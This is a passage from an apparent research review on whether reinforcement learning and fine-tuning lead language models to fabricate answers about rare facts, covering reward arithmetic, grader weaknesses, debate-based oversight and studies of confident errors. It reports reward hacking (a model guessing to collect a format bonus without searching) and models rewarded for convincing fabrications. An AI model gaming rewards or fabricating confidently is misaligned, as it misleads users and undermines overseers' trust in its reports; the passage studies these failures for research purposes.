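Training also never quite reaches the best possible average. If it stops within e points of the best, the model could still fabricate on up to e/c of prompts. With a shortfall of 0.01 points and c still at 1, that is 1% of prompts, ten times the share of rare prompts in this example. The model could therefore fabricate on every rare prompt, and this would account for only a tenth of the shortfall.

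Questions about rare facts may be far more common among users than in training. If they make up 5% of users' questions, the same model fabricates 5% of its answers, 50 times as often as in training, and its average loss rises from 0.001 points to 0.05. The increase comes entirely from the larger share of rare questions, because the model's guess rate on them, g, is 1 in both settings.

All this assumes that c is positive. Under binary grading c is zero, so even perfect training would give the model no incentive to abstain.

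The arithmetic shows how much fabrication a high average reward permits, but training may leave less. Reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, so a penalty on one rare question can give a clear signal even if there are few such questions. A developer can also score rare questions separately, and a hundred are plenty to reveal a model that guesses on every one.

The same arithmetic matters for oversight schemes whose promise of honesty depends on near-optimal training. One such scheme is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a set of debate rules as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering system is right on almost all questions from the training distribution, so questions about rare facts could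 be among the exceptions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed rules under which honesty is the best strategy on each individual question. But real training may only come close to the best strategy, and a system that scores 0.001 points below the best on average could still lie on one question in a thousand if each lie loses it a point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes to keep training the systems while people use them, with a debate about every answer. Training would then include rare questions as often as users ask them, which would raise m from 0.1% to 5% in the example above.

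### When a rare question teaches nothing

Many developers use variants of a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Olmo 3's version uses only the difference between each rollout's reward and the group's average. The standard version also divides that difference by the group's standard deviation, and the result is called the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

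A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable, and if every rollout earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

Suppose a model answers a question about an obscure poet's birthplace eight times. The table shows the advantages under two rewards. The first is a right-or-wrong reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The second is the same except that it takes away a point for a wrong answer.

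| Eight rollouts | Reward for right / abstaining / wrong | Advantage if right | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 right, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 8 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
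| 1 right, 1 abstaining, 6 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, the question has no effect on training unless the model answers it correctly at least once. If it does, training makes the right birthplace more probable, but discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as an invented town. This may raise k, but the reward does not favor a lower g.

The penalty reinforces abstaining as long as at least one rollout abstains. If all eight are wrong, each scores −1, so the group's mean is also −1 and subtracting it cancels the penalty. A model that always fabricates about obscure poets therefore learns nothing from the penalty.

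If a single rollout abstains with probability a, the probability that at least one of eight does is 1 − (1 − a)⁸, which is 57% if a is 10% but only 8% if a is 1%. If 0.1% of the 100,000 prompts in a run are rare, a model that abstains 1% of the time would abstain at least once on only about eight of those 100 rare questions.

When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. The two abstentions in the table get +1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 points or 9 points. The size of a penalty chosen to encode a confidence threshold therefore matters only in groups that also contain a right answer.

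Experiments confirm that a model has to produce a behaviour before a sparse reward can reinforce it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in size, so the results do not give an exact threshold. But reinforcement learning quickly succeeded when the researchers first used fine-tuning to make the quotation more likely, and failed when they used it to suppress the quotation.

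In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a related result for a simplified language model. If the model starts with a probability α of giving the correct response, the number of scored attempts it needs grows with 1/α. For responses it has almost no chance of producing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

These results suggest that abstention is much easier to teach than missing facts. "I don't know" is a short reply that suits thousands of questions, whereas a correct birthplace suits only one. After supervised fine-tuning, a model probably also says "I don't know" at least occasionally. Both papers find that partial credit can help a model reach responses it would otherwise almost never produce. In principle, rewarding guesses for being closer to a person's birthday could lead a model to the right date, but the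 model would learn only that one birthday.

Developers also tend to remove the questions that could teach abstention. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon for training a 106-billion-parameter model (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), most reinforcement learning stages drop prompts that the model never solves. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a recipe for models that search the web, keeps only questions the model gets right between one and seven times out of eight. These filters make sense under a right-or-wrong reward, because the questions they remove would have no effect on training anyway. With a penalty for wrong answers, a question that drew two abstentions and six fabrications would be useful, but such a filter would still remove it because the model never answered it correctly.

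A filter based on rewards would keep it. The recipe in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for a coding-oriented model from the software company JetBrains, discards only groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. Chang and colleagues also found that as the model improved, it kept becoming able to solve problems it could not solve at first, so their reasoning stage could use those problems later. That can happen with mathematics, but practice alone will not teach a model a birthplace it doesn't know.

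### What the open recipes contain

Most developers do not publish their post-training prompts. The table shows the prompt mixes of several recipes that list theirs, with the category in each that is closest to factual recall. It includes *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), which compares ways of combining reinforcement learning on different subjects.

| Recipe | Prompts | Closest category to factual recall | Share of prompts |
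|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 104,869 | Exam questions in many subjects | 6.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 171,950 | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.1% |
| Mellum 2 Thinking | 259,000 | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 4% |
| Mellum 2 Instruct | 260,500 | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 9% |
| Rufus-Air, reasoning stage | 121,161 | Science questions | 36% |
| Rufus-Air, final stage | 75,815 | No separate category | – |
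| *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities* | 134,104 | Science questions | 37% |

These mixes contain questions that test knowledge, but probably little of that knowledge is rare. Exams test what syllabuses cover, and a fact in a syllabus is likely to appear in many textbooks and web pages. Many of the science questions probably test reasoning more than recall.

Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to teach abstention, because they usually have no "I don't know" option and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The Mellum 2 developers reduced the number of multiple-choice questions because too many seemed to make the model worse at following instructions.

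Conversations with real users are a more likely source of rare questions. Olmo 3 Think's mix includes 7,129 prompts from WildChat, a collection of such conversations. If one in 20 asked about a rare fact, that would be about 356 prompts, or 0.34% of the whole mix. This estimate rests on an assumed rate, but it suggests that m is plausibly on the order of 0.1%.

The final stage of Rufus-Air used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations for training models to be helpful and harmless. Some of these prompts may also concern obscure people or places, but Chang and colleagues do not report what the prompts were about. They chose the dataset after comparing it with two others, mainly on how reliably a reward model could score the answers and whether the model kept its other abilities.

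An earlier stage of Rufus-Air, which trains the model to search the web, comes closer to sampling rare knowledge. Chang and colleagues first removed every question the model could answer from memory in any of eight attempts. They also removed questions it never solved with search or solved at least half the time, which left about 2,200 of 36,614. But this stage rewards the model for finding an answer, not for admitting ignorance. The model earns a positive reward only if it makes at least two successful tool calls, and it loses 0.1 points if it runs out of budget without answering. In an earlier version, any answer in the right format earned a small bonus, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

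No published study appears to have sorted the prompts in a post-training mix by popularity. The claim that these mixes seldom include rare facts is therefore an inference from their broad categories. Badhe and colleagues cite other work for their version of the claim but give no count of their own.

The closest these recipes come to a popularity check is a limit on fictional characters. Ettinger and colleagues found 1,284 appearances of the character Natsuki in a draft of Olmo 3's general chat data, which had 57,819 examples. They then limited each character to ten examples. This reduced repetition of the most frequent characters, a narrow group, but it doesn't show how many prompts concern rare knowledge.

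A proper audit should be possible for Olmo 3, because Mozafari and colleagues have built a searchable index of its pretraining text. Researchers could identify the entities in each post-training prompt, count their mentions in the index, and compare the results with those for the entities that WildChat users ask about. They would still have to distinguish entities that share a name, and entity counts would miss rare facts about frequently mentioned people, such as who Dante married.

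### Whether graders can recognise an invented fact

More rare questions will help only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for answers it accepts, 0 for abstentions, and −1 for answers it recognises as wrong. If it recognises a fraction q of fabrications and accepts the rest, a fabrication earns on average

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

If a grader recognises 90% of fabrications, the model loses an average of 0.8 points for each one. If the grader recognises only 30%, the model gains an average of 0.4 points for each, so asking it more questions about rare facts would train it to fabricate more.

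In the open recipes, graders often have little to check open-ended answers against. Ettinger and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to grade Olmo 3's chat answers. It was given a reference answer for some prompts but had to judge quality without one for others. They also turned off its thinking mode. This saves computation but may make rare facts harder to recall, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps most with such facts.

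Rufus-Air's final stage used a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the model it scored. Smaller models generally store fewer rare facts, so the reward model probably stores less information about obscure subjects than the larger model. Chang and colleagues also found that it could not reliably assess whether an answer met complex instructions, although its input contained both the instructions and the answer. To check an obscure birthplace, it would need information that is not in its input.

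This evidence is indirect because neither recipe's grader was tested on rare facts. But *When Rubrics Fail* found that a language model can prefer well-disguised medical hallucinations to correct answers.

There is even less evidence on human raters. Min and colleagues' annotators could check biographies because they had Wikipedia to compare them with. A hurried rater without a source may well prefer any plausible birthday to "I don't know".

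A grader that cannot tell fabrications apart by accuracy can still score them differently. Suppose all eight rollouts name the wrong town, but the grader scores one slightly higher because it reads better. The advantages are no longer zero, so training moves the model towards the more convincing fabrication. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference. Chang and colleagues calculate that when one of 16 rollouts scores higher than the rest, it gets an advantage of +3.75 whether the difference is a full point or a tenth of a point.

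They therefore dropped the division in their search stage, where the grader's scores were noisy. With everything else unchanged, the version without division scored 55.8% to 64.8% on held-out questions at different points in training, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the version with it.

A grader can check answers against documents instead of relying on its own memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave their grader documents about each question that the model being trained could not see. The grader split each answer into separate claims and gave credit for accuracy only if the documents supported all of them. Using documents should matter most for facts that few models remember. However, a true claim gets no credit if the documents don't mention it.

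### Whether lessons carry over from other prompts

The strongest evidence against this view is that training on a fairly ordinary set of factual questions can sharply reduce guessing. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on a mix that included TriviaQA questions and mathematics problems, some of them deliberately unanswerable. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1, and a wrong answer 0. They then tested the models on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data.

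Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 70.6% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly and 2.7% correctly. Afterwards it answered 5.0% or 13.0% incorrectly, depending on how the researchers had treated its reasoning in training. Its guess rate fell from about 73% to 5% or 13%. The other model, MiMo-7B, answered 51.1% incorrectly before training and 12.4% or 14.2% afterwards.

Even a reward of 0.1 for refusing could be enough to do this if Wang and colleagues kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Two refusals in a group with six wrong answers would then each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as with a reward of 1. The models also quickly learned to refuse. On TriviaQA, MiMo's rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy improved substantially only later.

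The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so training on one kind of question can change the answers to another. The calculation with m and c leaves this out, because it treats rare prompts as if the model could adopt a separate policy for them. Among models whose reward is within 0.001 points of the best, training may be much more likely to produce one that abstains whenever a subject is unfamiliar than one that abstains everywhere except in the long tail.

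Rufus-Air shows that such side effects occur. Its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 67.9% to 71.1% during a stage that trained it to follow instructions. The test has only 198 questions, so the gain is about six more correct answers and could be chance. The decline was clearer when Chang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF prompts without removing defective examples. The model became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and following instructions.

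Shared parameters can therefore spread a habit of guessing as well as one of abstaining. If nearly all the training rewards attempting an answer, the model may learn to attempt every question. During reinforcement learning, the share of false-premise questions that the instruction-following version of Mellum 2 detected fell from 24% to 18%. None of the six categories in its training mix was devoted to such questions. This is one result on a related skill, and it does not show which prompts caused the decline.

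Badhe and colleagues instead expect less fabrication, arguing that post-training leads models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong. If the training data contains few obscure questions, the model must have learned that caution from other prompts. Sparse sampling of rare facts is therefore compatible with more guessing or less, depending on what the rest of the training rewards and how far abstention carries over to facts unlike those in training.

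### Drawing questions from pretraining text

If post-training includes too few questions about rare facts, the obvious remedy is to write more of them from the pretraining text. A developer could pick a random statement from that text, have a language model turn it into a question, and show the source to the grader but not to the model being trained.

This would greatly increase the share of rare facts. If 20% of the statements are the only mention of their fact, as in the earlier birthday example, then about 20% of the questions will be about singletons. With c at 1, fabricating on all of them would lower the average score by 0.2 points instead of 0.001. By the same calculation as before, the loss would reach two standard errors after only 25 scored prompts instead of a million.

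Wang and colleagues have tried both halves of this method, but only separately. They took 2,000 long texts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and had a language model write a question about each. But the model in training could read the text, so it learned to stick to a source rather than to answer from memory.

For their closed-book questions with long answers, they hid the documents but started from TriviaQA, and they kept only questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts. This produces useful differences within a group, but it excludes facts the model never recalls. To include those facts, a developer would have to keep questions that no rollout gets right and make sure that some rollouts abstain. The developer could encourage abstention by first doing a little supervised fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", much as Clay and colleagues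 first raised the probability of their film quotation.

Questions written from web pages would introduce errors, because some pages are wrong and some questions will be ambiguous when their subject shares a name with someone better known. Grading answers against the page would then penalise some correct ones. A random statement may also concern something nobody would ask about, such as the price of a second-hand bicycle in an old advertisement. Weighting the questions towards what people ask would make the training more useful, but it would bring back some of the bias towards well-known subjects.

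Training on many unanswerable questions can also make a model abstain too much. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the version of Qwen3 that guessed least on SimpleQA also lost most of its few right answers, and its accuracy fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. Answers to longer questions also became shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2 for one version and 8.0 for the other, while the share of true claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2% and 75.7%. In the human evaluation, the trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of the biography requests. A reader might prefer a short, mostly true biography, but a test that counts a refusal as fully accurate would overstate the improvement.

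Another risk is that developers might use the same questions to teach the model the answers. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) simulated this by fine-tuning models on either the most popular or the least popular facts. The models trained on popular facts were about 10% more factual, and the advantage persisted when the test questions included increasingly unpopular entities. So adding rare facts to supervised fine-tuning could make answers worse, even about other rare facts. However, the simulation did not reward abstention, and a developer who wants the model to decline rare questions does not need to train it on the answers to those questions.

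## Whether post-training adds confident errors about rare facts

Several studies suggest that post-training makes a model's answers about rare facts worse, even if it seldom touches those facts. It may teach the model to guess, or it may raise the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. These two effects are easy to confuse. A model that names the wrong birthplace has fabricated it whether its confidence is 40% or 97%, but software that checks confidence can withhold the 40% answer and will probably let the 97% one through.

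### Fine-tuning on new facts

Supervised fine-tuning can encourage guessing if the example answers contain facts the model has not learned. For example, a training answer might correctly name the town where an obscure poet was born. If the model never learned the birthplace, the example may mainly teach it to name a town when it has not learned the right one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this problem in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, cite it among several papers showing that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination.

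Models are most likely to lack rare facts, so examples about those facts are the most likely to have this effect. But a model can also lack a fact that isn't rare, such as one about a famous event that happened after pretraining ended.

### OpenAI's reasoning models on PersonQA

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The first two columns of figures below give the results, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The card describes the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, which could mean a share of all questions or of those the model attempted. The last two columns give the guess rate, g, under each reading, assuming every question ended in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

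| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | g if the rate covers all questions (%) | g if it covers attempted questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 80 | 71 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 75 | 52 |

On either reading, o3 answered more questions correctly than the older o1 but guessed far more often on the rest, so it fabricated at least twice as many answers.

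These results do not show that post-training was responsible, because the three models may also differ in size and pretraining. The results also do not separate out errors about rare people. As far as Willison could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders cannot sort its questions by popularity. Reasoning models do not have to guess this much, since OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed far less than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

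### Confidence before and after post-training

It is more informative to compare the same model before and after post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, did this for five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They put 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to each base model and to its instruction-tuned version, the one that had been through post-training. If an answer had T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, they calculated its confidence as

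confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T).

They then counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The table gives these counts and two percentages calculated from the paper's main results.

| Model | Confident errors, base / tuned | Confident answers that were wrong (%), base / tuned | All answers that were wrong (%), base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 / 1,366 | 4 / 25 | 48 / 58 |
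| Qwen3 8B | 50 / 1,768 | 3 / 26 | 54 / 62 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 38 / 596 | 3 / 11 | 45 / 54 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 / 560 | 3 / 11 | 42 / 52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 / 2,061 | 4 / 23 | 49 / 57 |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. Their confident correct answers also increased, but by a much smaller factor. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, about 3–4% were wrong for the base models and 11–26% for the tuned ones.

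The total number of wrong answers rose much less, by 14% to 24%, so post-training changed the models' confidence in their errors far more than the number of errors. Some of the extra wrong answers may be refusals rather than fabrications, because the grading had no separate category for refusals.

Even the rise in total errors is uncertain, because the paper's appendix contradicts it. In the main results, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52% to 42% after tuning, but the appendix's breakdown by question set implies that it rose from 36% to 48%. Qwen3 8B made 35 times as many confident errors after tuning in the main results, but only 10 times as many in the appendix. Both sets of figures still show a large rise in confident errors.

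### How much the prompt matters

The base and tuned models also received different prompts. Each base model's prompt contained an instruction to reply with only the entity's name, followed by two worked examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. The tuned models received the same instruction in their usual chat format, but no examples.

Huang and colleagues also tested three tuned models without the chat format to try to separate the effect of the format from that of training.

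| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper concludes that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the increase. But dropping the chat format removed about half of Mistral's extra errors, two-thirds of Qwen's and 85% of LLaMA's.

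The paper also describes the prompts without the chat format as identical to those for the base models, but its appendix shows that they contained only the question, without the instruction or the examples. Giving both versions of a model exactly the same text would be a better test.

The general finding has independent support. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to report their confidence and found that tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, regardless of the chat template. OpenAI had also found that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Neither result separates rare facts from common ones.

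Comparing stages of post-training avoids some of the problems with prompts. Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy after each stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. Even excluding the base model, confident errors more than tripled from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, while answers stayed about three tokens long.

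Longer answers can make a model look less confident. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B made only 13 confident errors, compared with its base model's 186, because it replied in full sentences. A sentence can be worded in many ways, so its tokens have lower probabilities on average even if the model is sure of the name. At a lower confidence threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 to 1,341.

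### Whether rare facts suffer more

Huang and colleagues found that, on PopQA questions, confident errors peaked for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. This fits the idea that models fabricate most readily about names they half know. However, the range is very wide, covering everything that Zhang and colleagues called long-tail or infrequent in their retrieval tests. Huang and colleagues also show the peak only in a graph, so it is hard to tell how much comes from post-training and how much from lower accuracy on those subjects.

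The breakdown by question set is a second, rougher indication, because PopQA has more obscure subjects than TriviaQA. Its percentages come from the appendix counts, so they should not be combined with the main results.

| Model | PopQA questions with a confident error (%), base / tuned | TriviaQA questions with a confident error (%), base / tuned | Tuned model's wrong answers that were confident (%), PopQA / TriviaQA |
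|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 / 9.4 | 0.2 / 4.6 | 15 / 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.1 / 4.1 | 0.1 / 1.7 | 7 / 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5 / 5.4 | 0.3 / 2.5 | 10 / 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.6 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 3.3 | 13 / 10 |

After post-training, confident errors were at least twice as common on PopQA as on TriviaQA, partly because the models got more PopQA questions wrong. Their wrong answers were also somewhat more likely to be confident on PopQA, which suggests that post-training adds more confident errors about rarer subjects.

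PopQA's ambiguous names could also explain some of the difference, because a confident answer about a better-known namesake would count as a confident error. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from the five tuned models and judged 493 to be real falsehoods, but none of their categories for doubtful cases covered namesakes.

Confident errors about rarer subjects also seem to be a different kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues checked where the first token of the right answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced. For Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA, the median rank was 6, so the model was often close to the right answer. On PopQA, which covers rarer subjects, the median rank was 42, and the right token was outside the top 100 in about a third of cases. For Qwen, the median was 5 on TriviaQA and 16 on PopQA.

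The paper describes this as suppression of the right token, but the ranks do not show that post-training pushed it down. Showing that would require comparing ranks for the same questions before and after tuning. The right token came first about as rarely in the base model's few confident errors (4.1%) as in the tuned model's (3.8%). A simpler explanation is that the models could not produce these facts even before post-training, whether or not they had stored them, and that post-training made them more confident in wrong answers.

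Asking a model the same question again rarely helps. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question, 68.4% of Mistral's confident errors came back as the same false name. They present this as evidence that the errors are stable, but much of the stability follows from the 95% threshold. If each token in a three-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so a model sampling from its own probabilities will usually repeat it. Users therefore have little chance of exposing such an error by checking whether the model changes its answer. Badhe and colleagues add that common sampling methods discard low-probability tokens, so a right answer whose first token ranks 42nd may never appear.

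A model can still abstain when it is highly confident in an answer. Huang and colleagues told tuned models to reply "I do not know" if they were not completely confident. This instruction removed 75% of Qwen3 8B's confident errors, nearly all through abstention, but it also removed 35% of the model's confident right answers. In Mistral 7B, it removed only 8% of confident errors. Two models that assign similar probabilities to their errors can therefore differ widely in how often they guess when they are allowed to decline.

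### A limit on preference training

Huang and colleagues blame part of the rise in confidence on direct preference optimisation. Let Δ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and let β be a constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ(βΔ).

This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training never entirely stops widening the gap between the two answers. If a pair is about an obscure poet and the preferred answer names a town the model never learned to associate with the poet, training can still lower the loss by making the model more certain of that town.

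However, the push weakens as βΔ grows, because its strength is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 once βΔ reaches 3. The argument also applies directly only to facts that appear in the preference data. Those data probably contain few rare facts, so most of the added confidence about rare subjects would have to carry over from training on other prompts.

The proposed remedy is to stop the push at a ceiling. In the main version, the loss treats βΔ as no larger than

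3.8 × exp(−H / ln V),

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and H is the entropy of the starting model's first-token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. If the starting model is certain of the first token, H is 0 and the ceiling is 3.8. If it considers every token equally likely, H equals ln V and the ceiling falls to about 1.4. The less the starting model knows, the less preference training can add to its certainty.

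Huang and colleagues tested this on the tuned version of Mistral 7B, using 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before the extra training.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard method | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy (%), standard / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6 / 47.6 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8 / 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9 / 47.6 |

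The paper's headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth pass, compared with only 2.4% after one pass. The ceiling mostly prevented damage from repeated training on a small dataset, and removed few of the confident errors the model already had.

After one pass, accuracy was the same with and without the ceiling, so the models gave as many wrong answers either way. The ceiling would reduce fabrication only if something used the lower confidence to withhold answers. It may make that easier because, according to the paper, the spread of the model's final probabilities could be used to distinguish a confident error from a confident right answer 78% of the time with the ceiling and 62% without it, where chance is 50%. The paper does not break down the results by popularity, so it is unclear how much the method helps with rare facts.

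### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce particular falsehoods, even when it rewards only correct answers. For example, a model asked to name the world's highest mountain might write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and then answer correctly. The reward depends on the final answer but applies to the whole rollout, so training makes every sentence in it more probable, including the one about Arizona.

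To see whether models retain such falsehoods, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO. They used questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles, some of them book-length. For each training question that a model got right in some but not all of its eight rollouts, they picked a correct rollout and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They then turned that statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options, and put it to copies of the model saved at different points in training. The memorisation score is

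average share choosing the falsehood after the update − share choosing it just before.

The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods from rewarded rollouts and 0.17 for falsehoods the models produced on questions outside the training set. The models had often chosen the falsehoods before the relevant update. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's share rose from 41% to 45%, so the training strengthened existing errors more than it created new ones.

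Retracting a falsehood gave no protection. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model, and no difference was statistically significant. A second pass of training also left most of what the models had memorised intact. Adding a common penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the average QuALITY score by only about half a point.

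A further comparison suggests that the reward causes the effect. When Atmakuru and Goyal took falsehoods from rollouts with wrong final answers, the TriviaQA scores were negative for all six models, with a low of −3.01. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens some falsehoods and weakens others. Atmakuru and Goyal did not add up the two effects, so their study does not establish whether this kind of training increases fabrication overall.

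The same is true of its result on abstention. When "None of the above" replaced one of the other wrong options, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training had rewarded the falsehood. When the falsehoods came from wrong rollouts, they chose it more often, by 4 to 9 points on TriviaQA. Choosing "None of the above" means rejecting the listed answers, which is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

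Multiple-choice questions are also an indirect measure of fabrication. As Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, a model may pick a falsehood from a list but never write it in answer to an ordinary question. They therefore also tracked the probability of the model producing each falsehood when given only the original question. After the update, this probability rose sharply for rewarded falsehoods but not for those from questions outside the training set. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it still does not show how often the model would fabricate an answer.

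### Hard questions and rare facts

Atmakuru and Goyal found the strongest memorisation on the hardest questions, those with the fewest correct rollouts. They suggest this is because GRPO gives a lone correct rollout a large advantage. The effect may also be strongest for rare facts, since these are often hard to recall, but the finding doesn't establish this.

But a question can be difficult without being about a rare fact. A TriviaQA question about a famous person, for example, can be hard because its clues are obscure. The researchers had just trained the models on the stories behind the QuALITY questions, so page views would be a poor guide to how often the facts had appeared in a model's training data. The study also left out every question that a model never answered correctly, because there was no correct rollout to reward. The effect may be greatest for facts that a model recalls only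 occasionally.

The false statements can also be about subjects other than the question's. In correct TriviaQA rollouts, 27–46% of the reasoning sentences contained a false statement, depending on the model. While reasoning about a famous poet, a model may invent something about an obscure friend or a minor publisher. Training on ordinary questions could then reinforce fabrications about rare subjects, even if very few prompts are about them. Recording page views for the subject of each false statement, as well as for the subject of each question, would show how often the false statements are about rarer subjects.

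So far, only Huang and colleagues' page-view bands and their comparison of PopQA with TriviaQA directly address rarity. They support the claim that post-training makes models more confident in wrong answers about less popular subjects, at least in small open models, but they don't establish that it makes those answers more frequent. The PersonQA results show more fabrication in newer reasoning models, but not whether the people involved were obscure. The memorisation results concern questions that are hard for a model, regardless of how popular their subjects are.

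## Whether a model that learns to abstain also abstains on rare facts it was not trained on

So few training prompts ask about rare facts that a model can fabricate on all of them and still earn a nearly perfect average reward. Whether it does depends on how abstention generalises. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about a few hundred unfamiliar subjects might say it about all unfamiliar subjects, or only about those that resemble the ones in its training.

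Abstention carries over well if training lowers the guess rate, g, on rare questions it never covered, and if the model still answers the rare questions it can get right. Several experiments show that training can lower g on questions outside the training set. They also show that training on the wrong mix of questions can raise g, and that the model can start abstaining on questions it used to answer correctly.

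### How a few examples could affect every unfamiliar subject

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that a model's hallucinated answers tend to resemble the responses in its fine-tuning examples about things it had not learned. If those examples give birthplaces for unfamiliar poets, the model will tend to name a town when asked where another unfamiliar poet was born, whereas if they answer "I don't know", it will tend to reply that way instead.

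The training loss suggests why. Suppose a model can recognise that a subject is unfamiliar but has no other information about it. Let u be the fraction of unfamiliar training examples with the answer "I don't know", and let x be the probability that the model abstains on an unfamiliar subject. The average loss from the choice between abstaining and answering is

−u log x − (1 − u) log(1 − x),

which is smallest when x equals u. If 70% of the unfamiliar examples have the answer "I don't know", the model learns to abstain about 70% of the time on any unfamiliar subject, including subjects that never came up in training. If it always gives its most probable reply, it may abstain every time even when u is only 10%, because the other 90% of the probability is spread over many different towns.

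The formula includes the proportion of unfamiliar examples that end in abstention, but not the share of the training mix that unfamiliar examples make up. So a few of them could be enough to teach a model to abstain on rare subjects, provided it learns from them and recognises new rare subjects as unfamiliar.

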